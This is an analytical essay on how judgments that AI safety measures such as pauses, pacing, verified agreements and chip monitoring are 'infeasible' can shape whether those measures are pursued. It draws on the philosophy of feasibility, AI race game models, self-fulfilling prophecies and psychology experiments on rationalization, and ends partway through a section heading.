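# How perceived infeasibility shapes whether AI safety measures are pursued or abandoned

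## What it means to call a safety measure infeasible

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. The models may carry severe risks. One might help an amateur make a biological weapon, or act in ways that its developer can neither predict nor stop. A safety measure is any step to reduce such risks, and people have proposed many. Many of the people who reject a proposal agree that it would be good to have but say that nobody can do it.

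Some measures apply within a single company. Developers guard against misuse by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or by screening its inputs and outputs. They also protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them has the whole model and can try to remove its safeguards. An if-then commitment is a promise that, if a model reaches a stated capability, work will continue only once a stated safeguard is in place. In an outside evaluation, people who do not work for the developer test its models and check its precautions.

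Other measures affect the speed of development. Pacing deliberately slows the growth of frontier capability without stopping it. A pause stops the training or use of more capable models for a set time or until some condition is met. A delay only postpones one training run or release. In a verified international agreement, countries accept common limits and each can check that the others comply. A developer or country can take many of these steps unilaterally, whatever its rivals do. When several rivals act together, by agreement or under a law, the measure is coordinated.

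### Five claims under one word

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". These are separate claims that need separate answers, and "infeasible" alone can refer to at least five different claims.

People who call a safety measure infeasible sometimes mean that it is technically impossible. They may say, for example, that no filter will catch every dangerous request, or that no lock will keep out a determined intelligence service. Engineers can test these claims, and one working system refutes them. Failed attempts are weaker evidence, since they may show only that those designs failed. Whether a measure is feasible also depends heavily on the standard it has to meet. A filter that stops most amateurs but few experts does not catch every dangerous request, but it may still be well worth having.

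People who complain that a measure costs too much usually grant that it would work. To support the complaint, they need evidence about the lost money, time and customers, and about what the measure would achieve. The philosopher Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, argues that whether something is infeasible and whether it is extremely costly seem to be different questions. People drop an infeasible option from the discussion, but a ruinously expensive one should stay in if the alternatives might be worse. The effort an option takes is also a poor guide to its feasibility. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, imagines a husband who could stage his wife's favorite opera to save their marriage, though it would take all his time and resources. Trying to double one's money by betting it all on black at the casino is easy, but the chance of success is a little under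 half.

Calling a measure infeasible can also mean that it is politically out of reach. The evidence for this is votes, polls and the stated positions of a few governments, and it goes out of date quickly. Lawford-Smith points out that people once could have asked whether the emancipation of slaves or equality for women was feasible, and that both turned out to be. Because both examples are known successes, they show that judgments of political infeasibility can be wrong, but not how often they are.

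A different objection is that a measure is useless if done alone. A developer can stop its own training runs tomorrow, but that ability doesn't determine whether the world will be any safer afterwards. That depends on how far behind its rivals are and whether they would follow, race ahead or carry on as before. Game theorists call the situation an assurance game if each side prefers restraint as long as the others show it.

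Finally, a critic may say that nobody could verify an agreement. This is true if a cheat could hide enough forbidden work, for long enough, to gain by it. Whether that is possible is partly an engineering question about detecting chips and data centers, and partly a political question about who lets inspectors in. The claims of infeasibility also depend on one another. If governments refuse to sign because they cannot check on their rivals, better monitoring might make them willing to sign, and someone who treated the obstacle as purely political would overlook that possibility.

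Southwood lists three ways people mistakenly call something infeasible. They judge that it is unlikely to happen, or that it is wrong, and treat that as showing it can't be done. Or they confuse the proposal with a more demanding one. His example is someone who calls a carbon-neutral economy infeasible but means a carbon-neutral economy without higher petrol prices. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI. A pause that preserves the leading developer's entire lead may well be infeasible, but that is a much more demanding proposal than a pause.

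### Constraints and chances

Political philosophers long used the word "feasibility" without saying much about what it meant. In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Gilabert and Lawford-Smith try to fix this by treating feasibility as a relation between agents, the actions and outcomes they pursue, and the historical setting. They propose two tests, one categorical and one comparative.

Lawford-Smith's own paper spells out how such tests work. Hard constraints rule an outcome out. Logic and the laws of nature are the permanent ones, but there are temporary ones as well, such as the absolute limit of a budget or of the available workforce. Soft constraints only make success less likely: the economic system, entrenched institutions, culture and religion, and what other people are motivated to do. In her notation, an outcome O is feasible in the yes-or-no sense if some agent has an action A open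 to it for which

P(O | A) > 0,

that is, the probability of the outcome given the action is above zero. How feasible the outcome is, as a matter of degree, is

SF(O) = P(O | max A),

the probability of the outcome given the best action available.

Nearly everything in AI policy passes the first test, including a worldwide pause, which breaks no law of physics. Lawford-Smith accepts that this yes-or-no test rules out little, and thinks the useful question is how feasible something is, which people can then weigh against its value and risks. The "max" in the formula means that feasibility depends on the most effective action people could take. Whether a window can break depends on what happens when somebody throws a brick at it, not when somebody stares at it. Similarly, a vague pledge that comes to nothing is weak evidence about what a firm one would achieve. The outcome must also last as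 long as the proposal requires, so a six-month pause that collapses in its second week does not count.

*Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (Brennan and Southwood, 2007) gives an earlier and simpler definition of feasibility as "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". Its example is a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper on the morning of his daughter's hockey game. Going to the game is still feasible for him, because he would get there if he tried.

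"Reasonable probability" sets a threshold, and Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, is wary of thresholds. Two options above the threshold look equally good, even though one may be far more likely to succeed. An option below it can still be the right one to try. Suppose a murderer will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck on your first try. Of course you should draw, even though the chance of success is only 1 in 52, about 2%.

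People in policy arguments use "infeasible" as a yes-or-no verdict, which requires a threshold. The least misleading definition is probably that a measure is infeasible if it is unlikely to succeed even if the named actors seriously tried, within a stated time and at a stated cost. Nobody can check a claim that leaves out the actors, the time or the cost.

### "They will not" and "they cannot"

According to Gilabert, the philosopher David Estlund accepts for the sake of argument that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, but denies that people escape a duty because they cannot bring themselves to want to do it. For example, people who are so selfish that they will not carry their litter to a bin still ought to do so.

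Gilabert is not fully persuaded. The litterers seem to him unwilling rather than unable, and he thinks the real test cases are phobias and similar conditions, which Estlund sets aside. Their disagreement is about what follows from a true inability of the will, and neither philosopher thinks that predicting what someone will do establishes what they can do.

Phobias are a problem for any definition of feasibility based on what would happen if the agent tried. Southwood, who helped write the 2007 definition, has since argued against it with a case about the swimmer Michael Phelps. Suppose Phelps has a pathological terror of jellyfish, and somebody is drowning among some harmless ones. He would easily save the person if he tried, but there is no chance that he will try. The definition makes the rescue feasible. Many people find this hard to accept, though Lawford-Smith and Estlund are more willing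 to. Gilabert revises the definition to require that the agent be able to try, and looks separately at deciding to act, acting, and whether the action produces the result.

Companies can fail at any of these points. A chief executive might decide to stop a training run, only for the board to replace her before the order goes out. That would be a real obstacle at the stage of decision, and the evidence for it would be in the company's charter and its investors' conduct. Competitive pressure alone looks more like the father's warm bed than like a phobia, at least until someone shows that the company could not hold to a decision to stop.

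A harder problem is that some of the groups discussed in these debates are not agents. If someone claims that "humanity could pause if it tried", it is unclear who would do the trying. In Lawford-Smith's example, a fruit-pickers' union can pick a vineyard's grapes before they rot, but the same number of mostly unwilling people with no way of making decisions together cannot. She does not count such a crowd as an agent. Southwood thinks this leaves out too much, since many of the most important questions in politics are about whether a disunited crowd can become more united. He also notes that democracy might come to a country by slow evolution, without any person or body bringing it about. There is no settled theory of such cases, which include a global agreement on AI.

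### Whose attempt?

If a measure has a 10% chance of being tried, a 50% chance of success if tried, and no chance of happening otherwise, the chance that it happens is 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, or 5%.

An investor betting on whether the measure will happen should use the 5% figure, but a developer deciding whether to try it should use 50%, the chance of success if it tries. The measure fails to happen in 95 cases out of 100, and in 90 of those nobody tried. A developer that holds back because of the 5% is therefore treating its own reluctance as evidence that the measure wouldn't work. It should instead ask whether a 50% chance of success is worth the effort.

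A good reply to this is that one actor trying doesn't mean the others will, so different actors can correctly give the same measure different chances of success. Suppose the measure needs two developers, and the 50% applies only if both try. The first developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the second would join if it went first, so it should put its chance of success at 0.20 × 0.50, or 10%. A government that could legislate for both, and thought there was a 90% chance that both would comply, should use 45%. A campaigner who could raise the original chance of an attempt from 10% to 14% would raise the chance of success from 5% to 7%.

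Lawford-Smith counts other people's motivation as a soft constraint, because it is part of the setting in which an agent acts, but she does not count the agent's own motivation. On her account, it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in, because that depends on Kim. Brennan and Southwood warn that "we" can start to refer to a different group partway through an argument without anyone pointing it out. For example, "we can't slow down" may begin as a claim about one company and end as a claim about the whole industry.

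The rule about one's own motivation gets harder to apply when an attempt takes years. Gilabert describes a party leader, Celeste, who would do more for justice than her successor if she stayed at her best, but who has good reason to fear that power will corrupt her. He is drawn to both answers on whether she should count her own likely weakness, because she could resist, but it would be irresponsible to ignore the risk that she won't. A developer that makes an if-then commitment is in much the same position, since it may have to stop when stopping is most expensive. The developer can't use a prediction that it will give in as an excuse, but it can treat that prediction as a reason to hand the decision to someone else.

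### Steps that make a measure possible later

Something that is infeasible today may become feasible later. Someone who speaks no Portuguese cannot give a speech in it this afternoon, but they can take a class, and Lawford-Smith counts the later ability as one they can come to have. But Lawford-Smith does not want to call carbon neutrality feasible just because every country could take steps that would lead to it if all the others took them too.

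Gilabert describes a case in which people can move from their present situation, P, to either Q or S. S is better than Q, but people can reach the best outcome, R, only through Q. Anyone who looks only at the next step will choose S and lose R. Gilabert holds that people can have "dynamic duties" to change what they will later be able to do. His historical example is workers who first fought for the vote and then used it to win limits on working hours and rules on safety.

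Barnett and Scher (2025) make this kind of argument about AI in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects the present course of AI development to end in catastrophe. They favor an eventual worldwide halt but concede that there may be no consensus for one now. They first want an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let governments halt frontier development if they chose to. Much of it concerns monitoring specialized chips and securing model weights. The Off Switch is Q on Gilabert's chart, and the halt is R.

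A lack of political will for a halt is therefore a weak objection to building the switch. Gilabert raises stronger ones: the intermediate step Q may become entrenched and never lead to the goal R, or it may make some disaster more likely. Barnett and Scher call it uncontroversial that humanity should be able to stop, but in their comparison of scenarios they rate this path as difficult to implement, with a middling risk of locking in a bad outcome such as a lasting authoritarian regime, so a person could reasonably want a halt and still fear building the switch.

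Still, none of this comes up unless somebody is discussing the halt. In *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, Southwood argues that the word "feasible" marks out which actions are fit to deliberate about at all. If people use the word this way, a mistaken verdict of "infeasible" is unusually hard to correct, because it takes the option off the agenda and, as Southwood remarks, the error then escapes the scrutiny that might have exposed it.

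## How a belief that a measure cannot work can make itself true

A mistaken verdict of "infeasible" can last because nobody re-examines it, or because people act on it until it comes true. The sociologist Merton (1948) named this second process in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, defining it as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in a new way, which then makes the belief true. His example is a fictional bank in 1932 that has plenty of money until a rumor spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue frightens other depositors, and the bank fails within two days. Those who believed the rumor can now cite the failure as proof. Merton also describes two countries that each think war is inevitable. They arm against each other, and the expectation of war helps to bring it about.

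But some banks fail because they really were insolvent. To tell the cases apart, Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes asking whether the outcome would change if the belief were different and everything else stayed the same. He adds that at least some of the people involved must wrongly think the belief merely describes the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know that this is the reason, so he doesn't count this as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

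Biggs finds little evidence that bank runs, Merton's own example, often caused solvent banks to fail, even in the Chicago panic of 1932, where he places Merton's story. Runs did force some sound banks to suspend withdrawals, but solvent banks tended to survive because their large depositors knew more about their finances and kept confidence in them. So pessimistic beliefs can make themselves true, but perhaps less often than the idea's fame suggests.

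A belief that an AI safety measure cannot work could make itself true in three ways. Developers may not adopt the measure because they expect their rivals not to, nobody may fund the research it needs, and the time to put it in place may run out.

### Expecting the rival to race

Suppose two developers each choose whether to pace or to race. The numbers measure how good the result is for a developer, counting profit, standing and safety together.

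| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer paces** | 4 | 0 |
| **Developer races** | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival will pace. Pacing gives 4p on average, and racing gives 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pacing is at least as good as racing if

4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3.

Both developers would rather get 4 than 2, and neither would gain by racing against a rival it knew would pace. But a developer that puts p at 60% should race, because it expects 2.6 from racing and only 2.4 from pacing. If both put p at 60%, both race and get 2, whereas at 70% both would pace and get 4. This passes Biggs's test, since changing only the beliefs changes the outcome.

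The threshold is above one half because a developer loses more by pacing mistakenly than by racing mistakenly. A developer that paces against a racer gets 0 instead of 2, while one that races against a pacer gets 3 instead of 4. Biggs names unequal losses like these, together with a large loss from waiting, as one reason people act on false beliefs. A depositor who takes his money out of a sound bank loses very little, but one who leaves it in a failing bank may lose everything.

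Developers who understood all this would resemble Biggs's drivers more than Merton's depositors. But developers make the mistake Merton describes if each takes the other's racing as proof that the other would have raced no matter what anyone else did.

Now suppose verification lets a developer find out quickly that its rival is racing, so it can stop pacing before it has lost much. The lone pacer's payoff rises from 0 to 1. The expected payoff from pacing becomes 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is at least the 2 + p from racing when p is 1/2 or more. The developer that put p at 60% should now pace, although it trusts its rival no more than before.

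The result changes if the lone racer gets 5 instead of 3 and the lone pacer again gets 0. Racing then gives 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for every possible p, so a developer should race even if it is certain that its rival will pace. Game theorists call racing a dominant strategy, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A pessimist who predicts a race is right, and the pessimism does no harm, because developers would race even if they were optimistic. The verification just described wouldn't help either, because racing still comes out ahead by exactly 1, whatever p is, when the lone pacer gets 1. Somebody would have to make racing alone less profitable, for example with a fine.

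*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate, and each corresponds to a number in the game. High trust means a higher p. The other four factors are a larger shared benefit from cooperating (the 4), less harm to a company that cooperates alone (the 0), less advantage to one that defects alone (the 3), and a worse result when everybody defects (the 2). Only trust is a belief about what the rival will do, so people who want cooperation can also work on the other four. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), which summarizes the paper, gives four strategies: communicating risks and benefits, technical collaboration, more transparency, and incentives to meet standards.

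Askell and colleagues also point out that AI development may have no finish line, in which case companies would keep competing to stay ahead and have repeated chances to watch each other and revise p. If development is very fast, it is more like a game played once, and the incentive to cooperate is weaker. Askell and colleagues mostly assume that companies care only about profit. They think this is implausible and use it as a worst case, but warn that treating companies this way "can be self-fulfilling".

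### Does racing pay whatever the rival does?

A lot therefore depends on whether the lone racer gets 3 or 5, and the formal models of AI races give different answers.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between the teams.

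Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by about ε/μ, and winning instead of letting another team win is worth se to it. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain, εse/μ, equals the loss, ε/n, when

s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, every team chooses full safety. With two teams (n = 2), μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity is halved, both teams choose full safety without any agreement. With five teams and the original enmity, the chance of disaster is 80%.

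For given values of n, μ and e, the formula has only one answer, so a team that expects its rivals to cut corners by that amount is predicting correctly. But these values can change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity (e) by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects, and presumably people can also increase it by treating each other as enemies.

They also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capability. In the two-team example, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to about 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts its safety. This is consistent with the earlier result that verification helps, because developers in that two-developer game learn whether the other is keeping to the rules, not how close it is to winning. Real inspectors would probably learn some of both, so the design of an inspection matters.

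In this model, oddly, a team at full enmity considers a rival's safe victory exactly as bad as a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets the disaster be much worse. In that paper's model, two states are trying to build artificial superintelligence, a system far better than humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking. Each can race or pause. Winning by racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, and winning after pausing carries none. C is the harm from losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

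Take two evenly matched states, a winner who takes everything, and little uncertainty about the technology. Their formulas then give two thresholds for C:

- Below about 1.6, a state should race whatever its rival does. Roussel and colleagues call this "Preemption".
- Above about 8.9, it should pause even if its rival races. They call this "Safe Harmony".
- In between is "Trust", where each state should pause if it is confident enough that the other will.

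The worse a catastrophe would be, the less confident a state needs to be that its rival will pause. Under the same formulas, with C at 2, a state should pause only if it thinks there is at least a 79% chance that its rival will. With C at 4, a 31% chance is enough. Convincing both governments that the danger is greater may therefore do as much for restraint as getting them to trust each other. Uncertainty about the technology also favors restraint, because it makes each state less sure of winning a sprint. If that uncertainty doubles, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

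If one state is well ahead, a "Subversion" world is also possible, in which the leader should pause and the laggard should race. A leader that paused because it expected the laggard to pause too would be mistaken.

This preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, shows that racing is not necessarily the dominant strategy, but it doesn't establish whether racing is dominant in practice. Roussel and colleagues do not measure C. They argue that governments see the danger as growing, citing expert statements, summits and new safety institutes, but they also say that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model also uses "pause" in an unusual sense. When both states pause, one of them still wins and gets its superintelligence safely. This is closer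 to what people usually mean by pacing, so it would be a mistake to cite the model as proof that a lasting halt serves a state's interests.

In a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) takes the opposite view. He lists five conditions under which people get stuck in an outcome they all dislike: several independent actors, choices that affect others, a dominant strategy of pressing ahead, a better result for everyone if all hold back, and serious obstacles to enforcement. He thinks AI meets all five and is harder to govern than nuclear weapons were. He says a developer that races alone could capture the whole market, and one that holds back while others race becomes obsolete. In the two-developer game, this would make the lone racer's payoff 5.

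Dasdan's argument that everyone would be better off with joint restraint conflicts with his claim that racing is dominant. He says the winner will probably deploy an unsafe system before being able to control it, so the expected value of winning is negative even for the winner. If so, a developer that is sure its rivals will hold back has no reason to race. Racing is then not dominant, and Dasdan's own theorem allows joint restraint to be stable. He replies that developers may discount the danger or believe they can control what they build. But in that case a belief about the danger drives the race, and evidence might change that belief.

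He makes a similar mistake in listing bank runs as a case of dominance. A depositor in a sound bank gains nothing by withdrawing if everyone else leaves their money in. Bank runs have the structure of the original game, in which the lone racer gets 3, which is why deposit insurance can prevent them without making anyone more public-spirited.

### Talk of a race

If restraint depends on what each side expects of the other, talk of a race can damage it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance. Much of the article comes from a forthcoming paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh,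 an academic who wrote about AI race rhetoric with Stephen Cave in 2018 and again in 2025.

In the models, such talk could do harm by lowering each side's estimate of the chance that the other will hold back, or by increasing the enmity between them. In the two-team example above, doubling the enmity raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50%. Biggs notes that false beliefs can last when somebody gains by spreading them. Companies that want to avoid regulation gain from this belief, but people also gain from saying things that are true.

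An obvious objection is that the rivalry is real, whatever people call it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after a public call to prohibit the technology. The institute argued that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

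This is good evidence that a Chinese company is competing hard, and a change of vocabulary in Washington won't make it stop. It is much weaker evidence of what China would do if the United States offered a limit that both countries could verify. Rivals who distrust each other race whether the lone racer gets 3 or 5, so neither can tell which situation they are in just by seeing the other race. The institute's objection is also to stopping alone, so it doesn't apply to a coordinated measure. But to show that race talk caused the racing, the critics would need to find a government or company that would have held back if it had not believed the talk.

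### Tools that nobody pays for

Suppose a team wants to build a tool for checking what AI chips are doing. The tool would cost 10 to develop and be worth 100 if it worked. The possible backers give it a 5% chance of working, so they expect a return of 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is less than the cost, and turn it down. In fact the chance was 30%, so the project was worth 30 on average, three times its cost. The backers never learn this, because the only way to find out was to pay for the project, and years later they can correctly say that no such tool exists.

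The belief has made itself only partly true. Nobody has the tool now, but it is still false that it had almost no chance of working, and people arguing about policy easily confuse these two claims. If the true chance had been 5%, the backers would have been right to refuse funding, and an outsider would have seen the same lack of money and lack of a tool. The lack of a tool is therefore weak evidence that it can't be built, unless somebody has seriously tried.

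A small trial can help. Suppose a pilot study would show for certain whether the full project would succeed. Even the pessimistic backers think there is a 5% chance that the pilot would lead them to spend 10 and get 100, a gain of 90, so they should be willing to pay up to 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 for it. A real pilot would be less conclusive and therefore worth less, but the 5% estimate alone does not justify refusing to spend even 1 on it.

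Biggs describes an experiment in which researchers inverted the popularity rankings on a music website. The most popular songs lost listeners and the least popular gained them, but over time the very best songs climbed back because people could still listen to them. Nobody can try a tool that hasn't been built, so it can't recover in the same way.

Merton gives another example of withheld investment. White Americans who thought Black Americans inferior refused to "waste" money on educating them, then cited the small number of Black college graduates as proof. Mississippi spent five times as much on the average white pupil as on the average Black pupil. Biggs questions whether the belief explains the behavior. He asks whether white people would have paid for equal schools if they had come to believe that Black people were equally intelligent, and he suspects that the belief was more of an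 excuse for hatred and fear.

Similarly, a developer that calls an expensive safeguard unworkable might still refuse to pay for it after seeing it work. If so, its pessimism isn't what prevents adoption, and a successful trial would change only its stated reason for refusing.

### Waiting until it is too late

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments that do not want to restrain AI now could still do so if they later changed their minds. Barnett, who also helped write the "Off Switch" proposal, considers a scheme in which states would ban training runs above a certain amount of computation, gather AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips, restrict research that would weaken the ban, and check on each other. This can work only while training a dangerous model takes a great many chips and governments can find those chips.

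Barnett lists 15 developments that could make it harder or impossible. For example, chips could spread to places where nobody can track them, or developers could learn to train one model across many small clusters. Better algorithms could also reduce the number of chips needed. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a training run takes 100,000 chips today, an equally long run in two years would take about 11,000 at the slow rate and about 28 at the fast one. Inspectors might find 11,000 chips but would be very unlikely to find 28.

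A catastrophically dangerous model is harder to control once somebody has trained it. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone.

Barnett also rates how reversible each development is. He thinks it almost impossible to undo the creation or release of a dangerous model, the discovery of a new and more efficient way of building AI, or algorithmic progress. He rates some political obstacles as reversible, including weak enforcement, the influence of AI companies, and states' refusal to accept inspections. He cites the START treaties as a precedent for inspections, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. Officials who wait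 for political conditions to improve before they prepare may therefore find that the measures are no longer technically feasible.

If officials don't track chips because they think restraint is hopeless, and the chips spread, their belief has helped make itself true. But pessimism is only part of the cause, because a hopeful government that did nothing would lose just as much time, and algorithms improve regardless of what any one government believes.

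Barnett admits that there are no clear "points of no return", and concludes that governments should act early. This is reasonable if acting early is as small a burden as he says, but the lack of clear points makes his central claim hard to check, because nothing that happens in a given year would show that the window was not closing. He also concentrates on what would make restraint harder, although he allows that job losses or misuse might reduce public support for AI. Better monitoring or a frightening accident could also make restraint easier. If nobody can recognize the point of no return in advance, a claim that it has already passed needs good evidence too.

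Some of the early steps might also conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' results. Barnett wants the United States and China to share updates on their internal AI capabilities, partly to build trust. But in the Armstrong model, two hostile teams take more risks when they learn that they are nearly equal in capability.

### When pessimism is a cause, a forecast or a spur

A pessimistic belief can cause a measure to fail only if the measure had a real chance and the people who hold the belief can affect the result. They must also be close enough to their threshold for the belief to change what they do. In the original two-developer game, a fall in p from 70% to 60% makes developers switch from pacing to racing, while a fall from 50% to 40% changes nothing because both would already race at 50%. The belief must also go uncorrected until it is too late to save the measure. The large depositors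 corrected such a belief about solvent banks, and an opinion poll might correct politicians who have misjudged public support for a measure.

Pessimism predicts failure without causing it if racing is the dominant strategy, if the tool really did have a 5% chance of working, or if the people in charge would have refused regardless of their beliefs. The fact that a gloomy prediction could cause a failure does not show that it did. In Biggs's evidence from schools, when researchers persuaded teachers that randomly chosen pupils had high potential, those pupils did modestly better on IQ tests, so expectations do have an effect. But teachers' ordinary expectations are usually accurate, in that they match how pupils have already performed.

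Sometimes a pessimistic belief provokes the effort that proves it wrong. Merton calls this a "suicidal prophecy" and discusses it only in a footnote. It is most likely when the pessimist names a specific obstacle and someone with money and enough time wants to remove that obstacle. For example, American doubts about whether anyone could detect underground nuclear tests led the government to fund a large seismology program. Barnett presumably hopes for a similar effect, since he predicts that governments will lose control of AI but also lists things they could do to prevent this.

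## Experiments and surveys on how people respond to seeming inevitability

Believing that an outcome is inevitable might change what people want as well as what they do. The depositors in Merton's story acted on their belief and brought down their bank, but they still wanted it to survive. Someone who hears often enough that nobody can slow AI may decide that slowing it would be a bad idea anyway, and may then lose interest in evidence that it can be done. Psychologists have tested this idea on elections, tuition fees and traffic laws, but there appears to be no experiment that tests it on an AI safety measure.

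### Warming to whatever seems likely

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, predicted that people would devalue what seems out of reach, like Aesop's fox with the sour grapes, and would also see the good side of an unwelcome outcome that seems likely ("sweet lemons"). In the week before the 2000 US presidential election, they surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each person read one of five forecasts attributed to experts, ranging from a clear win for Al Gore (51% to 43%) to an equally clear win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be.

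Democrats and Republicans both rated a candidate higher when he seemed more likely to win, even if he was the other party's candidate. The rise in Democrats' ratings of Bush was only marginally significant, however. The forecasts did not reliably change the ratings of people who supported neither party, who should have been the easiest to sway if people were simply following the crowd.

People can infer from an election forecast what their fellow citizens think, so Kay and colleagues ran a second experiment without that complication. They told 203 Stanford students that the trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a very large or very small change in tuition. The students rated both large increases and large cuts as more desirable when they seemed more likely, but likelihood made no difference for small changes. A high likelihood softened the students' preferences but did not reverse them,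 since they still much preferred cuts to increases.

An earlier study by McGuire and McGuire looked for the same effect and did not find it. Kay and colleagues think this is because the events it used, such as higher ticket prices for sports, mattered too little to the students who took part. If they are right, preferences shift most among people who care most about the outcome. In AI policy, people who badly want restraint should want it less once they come to think it unlikely, and opponents should view it more favorably if it starts to look likely.

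### Certain restrictions and uncertain ones

People sometimes respond to a threatened loss of freedom by valuing that freedom more instead of accepting the loss. Psychologists call this "reactance". In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed that people rationalize a restriction if it is certain and resist it if they might still escape it.

They first asked 76 students about lower speed limits in cities. All the students read that experts thought lower limits would improve safety. One group also read that the government had decided on the limits and they would definitely take effect. Another read that the limits would take effect if a majority of officials voted for them, which was likely. Compared with students who read only the experts' view, those told the limits were certain favored them more, and those told they depended on a vote favored them less.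 Only frequent drivers showed either effect. This is weak evidence, with about 25 students in each group, and in the whole sample the result for the uncertain law just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06).

In the second experiment, 258 Americans learned about a ban on using a phone while driving. They valued phone use less when the ban was certain to take effect, but more when there was even a "quite small" chance that officials would vote it down. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India. This suggests that people were responding to how the ban would affect them, because a ban in India provides just as much evidence about whether such bans are a good idea.

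These results don't fit easily with the election study, in which a forecast that was far from certain was enough to make people see an outcome more favorably. Perhaps a driving ban feels like the loss of a freedom in a way that a new president or a higher bill doesn't. Attention may also matter. A follow-up paper, *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013), found that people reacted favorably to restrictive policies if nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or if something did but they had little mental capacity to spare.

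Laurin (2018) then studied the question outside the laboratory in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, which Bownds (2018) summarizes on a psychology blog. She looked at a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario, and the start of Donald Trump's presidency. People rationalized each change more in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before. They already knew it was coming, so they probably learned little about its merits over those few days. If the same holds for AI rules, a poll taken while a bill is still in dispute will understate how much support the law would have once in force.

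The implications of these experiments for AI are less clear. To most of the public, the technology itself seems inevitable. The election study suggests that voters might warm to AI if a senator told them nobody could stop it. But they might harden their opposition if they feel that somebody is forcing AI on them and see some chance of preventing it. Reactance isn't needed to explain why an AI developer fights a bill that may fail but complies with a law that has passed, since lobbying against a bill is worthwhile only while the outcome is open.

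Nobody outside the original research group appears to have repeated these experiments on a large scale. Laurin's field studies support the general idea in new settings, and she preregistered one of them, but she also led the 2012 experiments. Two attempts to replicate related findings have failed. FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a failed attempt in Japan in 2026 to repeat a 2005 study by Kay and others on how people defend the social system they live in. *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses the largest multi-laboratory attempt to replicate a classic experiment on cognitive dissonance, which also failed. Kay and colleagues built on both lines of theory. Their results may still be right, but it would be unwise to rely on the size of the effects.

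### Disliking the solution

People can also come to doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested this in four studies. Campbell explained in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." IFLScience reports that when Republicans read about climate change with taxes or government regulation as the solution, 22% accepted that the world would warm as much as scientists expect. When the solution was new technology promoted through the free market, 55% did. Supporters of gun control showed a similar bias in a study about crime, so it is not limited to one party.

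By the same logic, people who dislike government control might doubt that AI is dangerous if they hear about the danger only from campaigners for a halt. This prediction is based on research on climate and crime, and would need its own test. A more palatable solution also might not end the argument. Physics Today's *Journalists examine the solution aversion response to climate science* quotes the journalist Chris Mooney, who warned against assuming that praise for free-market clean energy would make climate change less divisive.

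Campbell and Kay measured doubts about the problem, but people who dislike a measure could also express that dislike as doubt that it would work. Biggs suspected something similar of the people who refused to pay for Black schools.

### Does a warning need a remedy?

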